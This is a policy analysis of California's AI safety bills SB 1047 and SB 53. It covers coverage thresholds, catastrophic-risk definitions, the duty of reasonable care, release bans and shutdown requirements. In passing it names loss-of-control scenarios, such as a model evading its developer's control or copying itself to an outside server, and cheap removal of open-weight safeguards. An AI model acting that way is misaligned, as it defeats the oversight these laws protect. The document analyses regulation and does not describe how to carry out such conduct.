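# What California gave up in moving from SB 1047 to SB 53

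## The two bills and what changed between them

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California bills about the safety of the most powerful AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, and a court could have decided whether they had. SB 53 instead requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan of their own design, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state.

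SB 1047 never became law, so California repealed nothing when it enacted SB 53. Saying that the state "gave up" a provision means comparing SB 53 with a bill that both houses passed but the governor vetoed.

Both bills cover three routes to catastrophe. In the first, people misuse a model to make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, or to attack computer systems that others depend on. The second is loss of control, in which the model acts in ways that neither its developer nor its user directs or can stop. The third is theft of the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Theft harms nobody by itself, but a thief can run the model on other machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot switch that copy off.

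### From the veto to SB 53

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an unofficial copy that matches the official text in substance, dates the proposal to February 7, 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the enrolled bill (the agreed text that goes to the governor), shows that the Assembly passed the final version on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the bill's opponents, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters.

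Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He argued that a test based on training cost and computing power would cover only the most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller and more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same stringent standards as one making critical decisions. He wanted any framework to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, which he thought this one lacked.

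In his veto message, Newsom did not specifically criticize the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement, the audits, the customer checks or the penalties. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". The message may not include all his reasons, but his stated objection was to the bill's scope. It gives little support to the idea that he vetoed the bill because of the provisions missing from SB 53.

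SB 53 did not resolve the argument about scope either. Like SB 1047, it selects models by computing power, with the same threshold, and leaves out small specialised models. The California Legislature more or less conceded this in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), where it wrote that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may be needed when they do.

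Newsom also announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted outside experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. It circulated a draft in March 2025 and published its final report on June 17.

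*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill but offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". It recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and that there be a system for reporting harms that appear after release. It also recommended that lawmakers be able to revise or replace the thresholds that decide who is covered. The report took a broader view of evidence than Newsom's message might suggest. It counted modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison, so a legislature need not wait for harm to occur before acting.

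None of the report's eight principles calls for a general duty of care, a shutdown capability or checks on the customers of computing clusters, and SB 53 follows the report in omitting them. The principles do favour robust ways of independently verifying companies' safety claims, but SB 53 provides less of this than the report advised.

Wiener had introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, while the group was still at work. At first the bill covered whistleblower protection and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The Senate passed it 37 to 0 on May 28 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), before amendments on July 8 added safety plans and incident reports. In a July 9 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener tied the new provisions to the working group's recommendations and said they would turn promises the leading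 developers had already made into law.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then strengthened the bill. Its analysis for the July 16 hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes amendments that added annual third-party audits from 2030, a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats, and a duty to disclose whether the developer could shut down a model under its control. The amendments also exempted companies with annual revenue below $100 million.

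Further amendments followed on September 2 and 5. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, written for a September 11 hearing, lists thirteen ways the bill had narrowed since July "to address opposition concerns". The bill no longer included audits or whistleblower protection for contractors. The revenue threshold had risen to $500 million, and the maximum fine had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. Developers would now send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, instead of publishing the assessments as the July text required. However, the definition of catastrophic risk had widened, because its casualty threshold dropped from 100 people to 50. The committee called the result "very light-touch". Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of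 Progress still opposed it.

The Assembly passed this version on September 12 by 59 votes to 7, and the Senate agreed the next day by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on September 29, a year to the day after the veto. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) describes it as a set of "commonsense guardrails" that would let innovation continue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives January 1, 2026 as the effective date and traces key elements of the act to the working group.

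### Which models and which companies

SB 1047 imposed duties based on the model, regardless of the developer's size. A "covered model" was one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at a cost above $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on additional data) also counted if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency was to update the computing thresholds every year, but it had no power over the dollar amounts, which could only rise with inflation.

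SB 53 keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations, but drops the cost test for models and adds a revenue test for developers. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Every developer of a frontier model has some basic duties, but the heavier ones fall only on a "large frontier developer", whose corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

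If a start-up uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a first training run and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, so SB 53 counts the result as a frontier model. If all of that computing costs $70 million at cloud prices, SB 1047 would not have covered the model, because the cost is below that bill's $100 million threshold.

Suppose the same start-up then spends about $300 million of investors' money training a successor with 5 × 10^26 operations, while its revenue is still $50 million. Every duty in SB 1047 would have applied. Under SB 53, the company must publish some basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents, but it does not need a safety plan. The act's fines for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers.

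SB 1047's cost test would have weakened as computing got cheaper. For a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations, the $100 million threshold works out to one dollar per 10^18 operations. Once cloud computing costs less than that, a model can exceed the computing threshold and still fall outside the bill, and each further fall in price exempts larger models. The state agency could not have fixed this, because the $100 million was in the statute. SB 53 avoids this problem but gives up a good deal elsewhere, because a well-funded company with little revenue can build a model as powerful as any other and have very few duties. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic exceed all of these thresholds anyway, so the change in duties matters far more for them than the change in scope.

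A second difference is that SB 1047 was not limited to general-purpose models. It could have covered an enormous model trained only on protein sequences, which SB 53 excludes at any size because it is not a foundation model. The act Newsom signed therefore covers fewer specialised models than the bill he vetoed, even though he had worried about such models.

SB 1047 also extended many of its duties to "covered model derivatives", such as unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and smaller fine-tunes. Read literally, the enrolled bill covers a fine-tune below the computing threshold only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a cheaper one would be neither a covered model nor a derivative. The legislature probably didn't intend that, and a court might have interpreted the wording differently.

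### Critical harm and catastrophic risk

SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, whether the model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. Harm on that scale from a model acting with limited human oversight counted too, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious enough crime, as did other grave harms of comparable severity. The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

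SB 53 has "catastrophic risk" instead. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing one of the weapons above;
- the model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
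- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 has no catch-all category of harm. Both bills exclude harm from information that was otherwise publicly available, and SB 53 also excludes lawful federal government activity and losses in share value.

The change matters most for cyber misuse, because the enacted definition leaves a gap for AI-assisted hacking by people, which is surely the more familiar danger. Suppose a criminal gang follows a model's precise instructions to black out a regional power grid, causing $700 million in damage without hurting anyone. That is a critical harm under SB 1047. SB 53 does not cover it, partly because the damage is under $1 billion. The same attack with $2 billion in damage would still not be covered, because people were directing it and the act's cyberattack clause applies only to a model working without meaningful human oversight. The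 July version of SB 53 would have covered the larger attack, since its list of dangerous capabilities included assisting in a cyberattack as well as conducting one.

SB 53's definition is arguably better on loss of control because it names evasion of control directly, whether or not the conduct would be a crime. Under SB 1047, the same event would have had to fit the clause about criminal conduct or the catch-all. Neither definition mentions stolen weights, but other provisions address them. SB 1047 would have required reasonable security against theft, while SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its security for unreleased weights.

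SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, while SB 53 mostly requires them to assess catastrophic risk, manage it according to their own plans, and tell the state or the public about it.

### What SB 53 requires, and how much of it is new

SB 53's central requirement is that a large frontier developer write, publish and follow a safety plan, called a "frontier AI framework". The plan must cover how the company identifies and addresses dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents, and handles the risk from its internal use of a model. The company must review the plan every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that breaks its plan can be fined, but the act sets no minimum for what the company must promise in it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy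 and Consumer Protection wrote in September that developers need only explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

Most of these requirements come from SB 1047. Its "safety and security protocol" was also a written plan that the developer had to follow, review annually and publish with redactions, with the same 30 days to publish changes. SB 53 removed the outside standard that the plan had to meet.

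SB 53's requirement for a public report on each model is largely new. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a "transparency report" with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The system card that companies often publish with a model can serve as the report. SB 1047 would have made developers keep detailed test results on file and send the Attorney General a signed statement, but the public would have seen only redacted copies of the safety plan and the audit.

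Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. SB 1047 would not have required these regular summaries, but it would have required developers to assess a model before using it internally and barred that use if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable.

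Both bills require incident reporting, but SB 1047 set a deadline of 72 hours, while SB 53 normally allows 15 days and covers a narrower set of events. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents. Both bills protect whistleblowers. SB 1047 covered employees generally, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical-harm risk. SB 53's new protections cover only employees responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law still applies to other employees.

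SB 53 goes furthest beyond SB 1047 in its ban on false statements. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one also may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its framework. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt. SB 1047's clause on misleading statements about the safety plan added little, because it applied only to statements that already broke another state law.

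The table shows what SB 1047 contained and SB 53 does not.

| Provision | What SB 1047 would have required or allowed |
| --- | --- |
| Reasonable care | Developers take reasonable care to prevent critical harm |
| Ban on dangerous models | No release or internal use if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable |
| Full shutdown | Developers can promptly stop training and every copy they control |
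| Security standard | Reasonable protection against theft and misuse, even by sophisticated attackers |
| Traceability | Reasonable care to make a model's actions attributable to it |
| Third-party audit | A yearly independent check of legal compliance from 2026 |
| Signed compliance statement | A senior officer reports to the Attorney General each year |
| Access to the full plan | The Attorney General can demand the unredacted version |
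| Know-your-customer rule | Computing clusters identify customers able to train a covered model |
| Harm-linked penalty | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then up to 30% for later violations |
| Injunction and damages | The Attorney General can seek court orders and compensation |
| Board of Frontier Models | A state board approves new thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance |

SB 53 keeps traces of a few of these. In place of the board, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027, on whether to update the act's definitions, but it cannot change them itself. SB 53's own text offers injunctions only to whistleblowers who face retaliation. All that remains of the duty of reasonable care is one line in the findings, where the legislature wrote that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

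## The duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing dangerous models

Section 22603 of SB 1047 contains most of the bill's duties on developers. Some apply before a model's training starts, and others apply before anyone puts the model to real use. The word "reasonable" appears at almost every stage, but the bill does not define it.

### Section 22603 step by step

Before training a covered model, a developer had to have reasonable cybersecurity in place. According to AGORA's copy of the bill, the protections had to guard against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification, and suit the risks of that particular model. Those risks included "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled, well-funded attackers such as a foreign state's hackers.

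A developer with appropriate protections would not have broken this rule just because an attacker stole the weights. A reply to *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, an online post criticizing an earlier draft, made this point, and the final text supports that reading. A court could hardly have expected perfect security anyway. Anthropic (2026), announcing a new version of its safety policy, quoted a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

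The developer also had to be able to shut the model down and had to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe protections that would satisfy the duty of reasonable care "if successfully implemented", so the developer could choose its methods but had to meet that standard. The protocol's requirements had to be clear enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The developer also had to explain how it would test for unreasonable risk, including the risk that someone would modify the model later or use it to build another dangerous one.

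Senior staff had to make sure that the company carried out the protocol as written. The developer also had to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risk, so following the protocol was not a complete defense if the company had ignored an obvious precaution that the protocol left out.

Earlier drafts required more detail at this stage. In a July 2024 letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) complained that a developer could not realistically specify every test before a training run that might last several months. The legislature accepted the point. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that under the amended bill developers would record their specific tests before release instead of before training.

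After training a model and before using or releasing it, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. The developer also had to take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model.

Section 22603(c) of SB 1047 would have banned developers from using or releasing a covered model "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

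The ban depends on how dangerous the model is, while most of section 22603 depends on how careful the developer has been. If a developer runs every test that experts know of and installs the best safeguards available, but the model still gives amateurs serious help in making a nerve agent, the developer has probably taken reasonable care but still cannot release the model. In its analysis of a June 2024 draft, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) expected the ban to apply "only in extreme cases".

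Models with openly published weights are a hard case. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that a determined person could remove the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore decide that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities was careless, however good its safeguards were at release. The bill didn't prohibit open release, but a developer would have had to judge the model roughly by how it would behave without its safeguards. A $2.50 fine-tune may fall outside the bill's definition of a derivative, as the previous section explained, but that would not have helped the developer much, because the original model would still have materially enabled the harm.

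### Internal use and the exemption for testing

The duties before use and the ban covered everything a developer might do with a model except work "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of it or to complying with the law. The bill needed some such exemption because a developer has to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous. In its July letter, Anthropic had warned of a catch-22 in an earlier draft, which could be read as forbidding outside testing of a model until the developer had tested it.

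The exemption covers staff who run an unreleased model in a sealed environment to test whether it can write malware. It does not cover having the model write code for the company's products, so the developer must assess the model and add safeguards before staff use it that way. Using the model for research on the company's next model would probably not be exempt either, since the exemption covers only the training and evaluation of "the covered model".

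The word "exclusively" meant that a company could not get around this by letting its engineers use the model for everyday work and logging the results as test data. The evaluation also had to be "reasonable", so a developer that tested a model's hacking skills on a machine with an open internet connection might have lost the exemption. The duties that began before training had no exemption for testing, so the requirements for cybersecurity, the ability to shut down and "other appropriate measures" applied throughout.

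According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis (2024), the March 2024 text of SB 1047 barred developers from starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, unless they could first show that the model would lack hazardous capabilities. That rule was gone by August, and the final bill's ban applied only to use and release, not to training.

SB 53 does not ban releasing a dangerous model or using one internally. It lets large developers decide how much risk is too much, but their frameworks must describe how they review their risk assessments when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally".

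### How a court would have judged care

Calvin describes reasonable care as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the bill, explains an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which is too circular to clarify much.

Section 22606(b) was more useful. It listed four things for a court to consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

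- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigor with which it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

These were all "relevant but not conclusive". The comparison with other developers would probably have mattered most in practice, because it would have given a court something concrete. If one company had skipped a test that its four main rivals all ran, the Attorney General would have had a simple case. If all five had skipped it, the comparison would have helped the defendant, and a court would have needed other evidence to find the whole industry careless, such as expert testimony or government guidance that the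 companies had ignored.

The list was a late addition. In July, Anthropic had proposed that the quality of a company's plan should count in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care, and the August amendments put that into the bill. The same amendments changed the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care".

Under the June draft, the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. Opponents claimed that developers would have to guarantee the safety of every possible use, which researchers at Caltech called virtually impossible. But as Brookings points out, the draft stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Brookings thinks this misreading probably contributed to the change to "reasonable care". It expected the new standard to be less rigorous but more legally certain,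 because courts have applied it for hundreds of years.

The two standards lead to different results when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic described such a case in February 2026. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous. Anthropic had responded by adding stronger safeguards as a precaution.

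A developer in that position would have struggled to give reasonable assurance unless its safeguards were good enough to support a confident claim of safety. It could more easily have shown reasonable care, because it had investigated the danger and taken precautions. But the ban would still have applied, and it is hard to guess how a court would have treated a risk the developer could not measure.

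### Strict liability and negligence

Some summaries describe SB 1047 as much harsher than it was. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, wrote in 2025 that the bill had "imposed strict liability provisions on developers". The California Chamber of Commerce claims on its policy page *Artificial Intelligence* that the bill sought to make developers guarantee that their models would never cause certain harms.

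Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. If attackers found an entirely new way around a model's excellent safeguards and used it to black out a city, a strictly liable developer would have to pay. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer had broken one of its duties, and the blackout alone would not have proved that. The ban on releasing dangerous models came closest to strict liability, since good intentions were no defense, but a violation still required an unreasonable risk, not just a bad result.

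Supporters of strict liability didn't think the bill provided it, and Gabriel Weil criticized an early version for this reason in *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024). He argued that building such models resembles blasting or hazardous waste disposal, activities so dangerous that the law can make people pay for the harm they cause even if they took care. He thought that proving a safety plan inadequate would be "extraordinarily difficult" if nobody had thought of a better one. A developer that did only what everyone else did could then cause a disaster and owe nothing under the bill.

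Ordinary negligence is harder to distinguish from SB 1047's duty because the two use much the same standard. California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill. Brookings concluded that SB 1047 largely clarified what that existing duty meant for AI developers.

That is true of the standard but understates the change in how the law would work. Negligence lets an injured person claim compensation after the injury. SB 1047's duty began before training, and a developer could break it without hurting anyone. The state would have enforced it, too, so nothing depended on victims having the money and patience to sue. (The Attorney General could seek a court order before any harm, but fines required harm or an imminent threat.)

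SB 1047 also addressed the awkward question of how far negligence law requires a developer to protect people from someone else's misuse of its model. In an August 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) counted this among the bill's main benefits. The company thought the bill made clear that developers "may share responsibility for foreseeable downstream risks" and tied their liability to the quality of their safety plans. SB 53 has nothing comparable. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes that the law does not make developers liable for what others do with their models.

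### A weak framework, followed perfectly

A large developer breaks SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework. A hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue and a very weak framework shows how this differs from a duty of care. Once a year, the company gives its newest model a multiple-choice biology quiz. It treats the model as dangerous only if every answer is right, and in that case it adds a warning to its terms of service. Its framework covers the other required topics just as thinly. The company publishes the framework, runs the quiz on time, and releases every model it trains.

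The company has probably complied with SB 53. Its framework must describe how it approaches each topic, but, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September 2025, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". The Attorney General has one argument against this. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, a framework has to consist of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a quiz and a warning hardly mitigate anything. Courts must also interpret the act liberally. But a judge would have to read a minimum standard into a definition when the legislature had avoided setting one.

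The Attorney General would have a better case if the company had exaggerated its safety, because SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that openly admits to doing very little is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that does somewhat more but exaggerates it.

Under SB 1047, the same company would have broken the law before it started training. The quiz and the warning would not have been reasonable care even if the company had carried them out perfectly, and comparing them with its rivals' protocols would have made that easy to show. If the finished model posed an unreasonable risk, the company could not have used or released it.

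Suppose a company with a good framework has promised to run a three-month trial with outside biologists before releasing any model that scores above a certain level. Its new model scores above that level, and that same week a rival launches a similar product. On Monday the company changes its framework to make the trial optional, and on Tuesday it releases the model.

SB 53 gives the company 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification, so the public might not see the change until four weeks after the release. The act doesn't set a standard for the justification, so "our competitor launched first" would apparently be enough. The company does face some legal risk, because the act doesn't specify when a change takes effect and the Attorney General could argue that the previously published version still applied on Tuesday. The company must also summarize its risk assessments when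 it releases the model, and an attentive reader might notice that the trial was missing. If the company had waited to release the model until the new framework was on its website, the Attorney General would not have even the argument about timing.

SB 1047 also let developers change their protocols, but the new protocol had to meet the same standard as the old one. The company would have had to defend its decision to drop the trial, and its earlier promise would have been evidence against it. It might still have won, because it was free to drop the trial if the trial went beyond what reasonable care required.

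### Companies that loosened their frameworks

Companies have loosened their safety policies, and two have cited competition as a reason. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Under the new version, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

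OpenAI presented the update to its Preparedness Framework as a way to make its safety work more rigorous and transparent, but the change for high-risk models may be smaller than that suggests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent analysis, explains that a model rated "high" for biology or hacking gets security controls and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse. The analysis also found that OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do at the "critical" level. The exception for rivals is harder to defend, because OpenAI's model would be no safer if a competitor had also released a dangerous one.

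A company that puts such an exception in its SB 53 framework can use it and still comply. Using it would have been riskier under SB 1047, though perhaps not by as much as one might expect. The bill excused harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, but it did not count other covered models as "elsewhere", which would have weakened the defense of a company copying its rival. But the bill also excluded harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled. According to the *Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same thing anyway. The company could have argued that the attacker could have, because the rival's model was already available.

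On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The commitment had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and version 3.0 removed it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain the company's reasoning that if it paused and its competitors did not, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Version 3.0 also replaced Anthropic's own commitment to security strong enough to keep out state-level thieves with a recommendation for the whole industry. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

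People disagreed about how bad this was. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on its models' overall risk. The old commitment was also weaker than many believed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without equivalent ones.

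SB 53 was already in force by then, but it seems to have had little bearing on the decision. The commitment to pause was part of Anthropic's voluntary policy, which was separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it had published in December 2025 to comply with the act. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) quotes a blog post in which Anthropic praised the act for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments to transparency. Anthropic abandoned the commitment to pause publicly, announcing the new policy and explaining its reasons on the same day. A company willing to explain itself in public can weaken even its SB 53 framework in the same way.

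SB 1047's ban would have turned part of Anthropic's old commitment into law. It would have barred any covered developer from using or releasing a model while the risk was unreasonable, though it would not have required a pause in training. Because the ban would have applied to competitors too, it would have addressed some of Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. But California would have found it much harder to enforce the ban against a developer with no business in the United States.

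### Would the duty have made a difference?

The argument for the duty starts from the claim that companies may set their own standards too low. Anthropic itself warned in its August 2024 letter that with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes or regulation through insurance.

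The main objection is that nobody knows what the right standard is. Anthropic had argued this too in July, saying that best practices in AI safety were still "the subject of original scientific research". It feared that state agencies would guess wrong and lock the industry into poor methods. Others thought the standard was too vague. One critic of the amended bill, quoted in SC Media, asked who would evaluate reasonable care and whether it would be a government board.

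Leaving the final decision to a court would have had some drawbacks. Jurors with no technical background might have had to decide how many weeks of testing were enough for a model unlike any before it, and developers could not have known in advance exactly how much care was enough. But the duty did not prescribe any method, so it was unlikely to lock developers into one. Its vagueness is also a bigger problem for careful companies in disputed cases than for careless companies, since a jury doesn't need much expertise to see that an annual biology quiz is inadequate.

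Supporters can also argue that competition pushes standards down, and the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic are fairly good evidence for this. But competition has sometimes pushed standards up. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly like Anthropic's within months of its first one, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies in all that have followed Anthropic. Anthropic has also promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. The promise it gave up in 2026 was about future safeguards, which would have been far more expensive than its existing ones and which matter most if later models are more dangerous.

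The same pressure could have weakened the duty of care. If every leading company lowered its standards together, each could point to the others to show that it was no worse than average. The ban was firmer because a model does not become less dangerous when competitors release similar ones, although courts might have changed their view of what counts as an "unreasonable" risk over time.

A ban can also discourage companies from being honest about a model's dangers. Anthropic found that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. SB 1047 would have attached legal consequences to the same kind of finding. A company that tested thoroughly and got an alarming result would have created evidence for the Attorney General. The bill's requirements for detailed test records and outside audits would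 have made it harder for companies to avoid looking for dangers, but probably not impossible.

The last part of the argument is that negligence law comes too late, or is too uncertain, to make up for a weak framework. Opponents of a separate duty have their best reply here, because SB 53 leaves negligence law in place. The act does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws or limit existing legal remedies, and SB 1047 had an almost identical clause. A company that fully follows its published framework can therefore still lose a negligence case. The framework may even help the plaintiffs, since Anthropic's July letter described such plans as records of what companies consider reasonable care.

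California also made these cases somewhat easier to bring. In 2025 Newsom signed AB 316. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the law stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs must still prove that the defendant was careless and that this led to their injury.

The line in SB 53's findings about developers "taking due care" adds very little, because no section of the act makes due care a duty or penalizes a developer for failing to take it. A court might cite the line as a sign that lawmakers expected developers to take care. The same sentence gives transparency as the legislature's aim, so the line also reads as an admission that transparency would not be enough.

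The threat of a negligence suit also deters too little when the harm is very large. Weil points out that a catastrophe could cost more than a company and its insurers could pay. Once damages are high enough to bankrupt the company, it pays nothing more for a worse disaster. SB 1047's fines would not have fixed this, since the August amendments limited them to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Brookings thought that narrowing the state's power to act before harm occurred had greatly reduced the bill's protection.

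But negligence law offers no remedy for a near miss. Suppose a company releases a model that could easily help someone poison a city's water supply, and by luck nobody tries. No one has been injured, so no one can sue for negligence. If the company followed its framework and told the truth about it, it has not broken SB 53 either. Section 22603(c) of SB 1047 would have made the release illegal from the first day.

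## The capability to shut a model down

A developer can test a model thoroughly and still wrongly conclude, in good faith, that it is safe to release. To limit the harm from such mistakes, SB 1047 would have required developers of covered models to be able to shut them down. Developers would have needed this capability in place before training began.

### What had to stop

SB 1047 called this a "full shutdown". According to AGORA's copy of the bill, all of the following had to stop operating:

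- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model that the developer controls;
- every covered model derivative that the developer controls.

Derivatives included copies combined with other software, so a shutdown also had to stop an agent made by connecting the model to a web browser. The bill's drafting gap for cheaper fine-tunes matters for shutdown because a developer might host thousands of them for its customers.

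The developer had to be able to do all this "promptly", but the bill did not define that word or say what counted as control. A model that a developer runs on rented servers is surely under its control. If a cloud company runs the model under license and sells access to its own customers, control probably depends on whether the contract lets the developer turn the model off.

After a full shutdown, the developer could keep the weights on a disk and restart the model once it had fixed the problem. A company will shut down a model more readily on weak evidence if it can reverse the decision the next day.

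The bill also required a developer's safety and security protocol to describe "in detail the conditions" for a full shutdown. It did not list any conditions, but it required developers to carry out their protocols as written. If a company had promised to shut down any model that copied itself to an outside server, and then kept such a model running, it would have broken the law. Choosing absurdly narrow conditions would not have been a safe way around this, because the protocol as a whole had to meet the standard of reasonable care.

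The public might never have seen the conditions for a shutdown. SB 1047 would have let developers redact the published protocol to protect public safety, and there is a decent argument for redacting these conditions, since an attacker who knows what triggers a shutdown can try to avoid or cause one. The Attorney General could have read the unredacted protocol.

Under SB 1047, a developer shutting down a model would have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in California. A power station in Nevada would have counted only if losing it would seriously hurt California.

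### Who decides to use the switch

A full shutdown goes much further than withdrawing a product. When a company removes a model from its app, its engineers may still be using the model, business customers may still have access under contract, and an improved version may still be in training. A full shutdown would have had to stop all of that.

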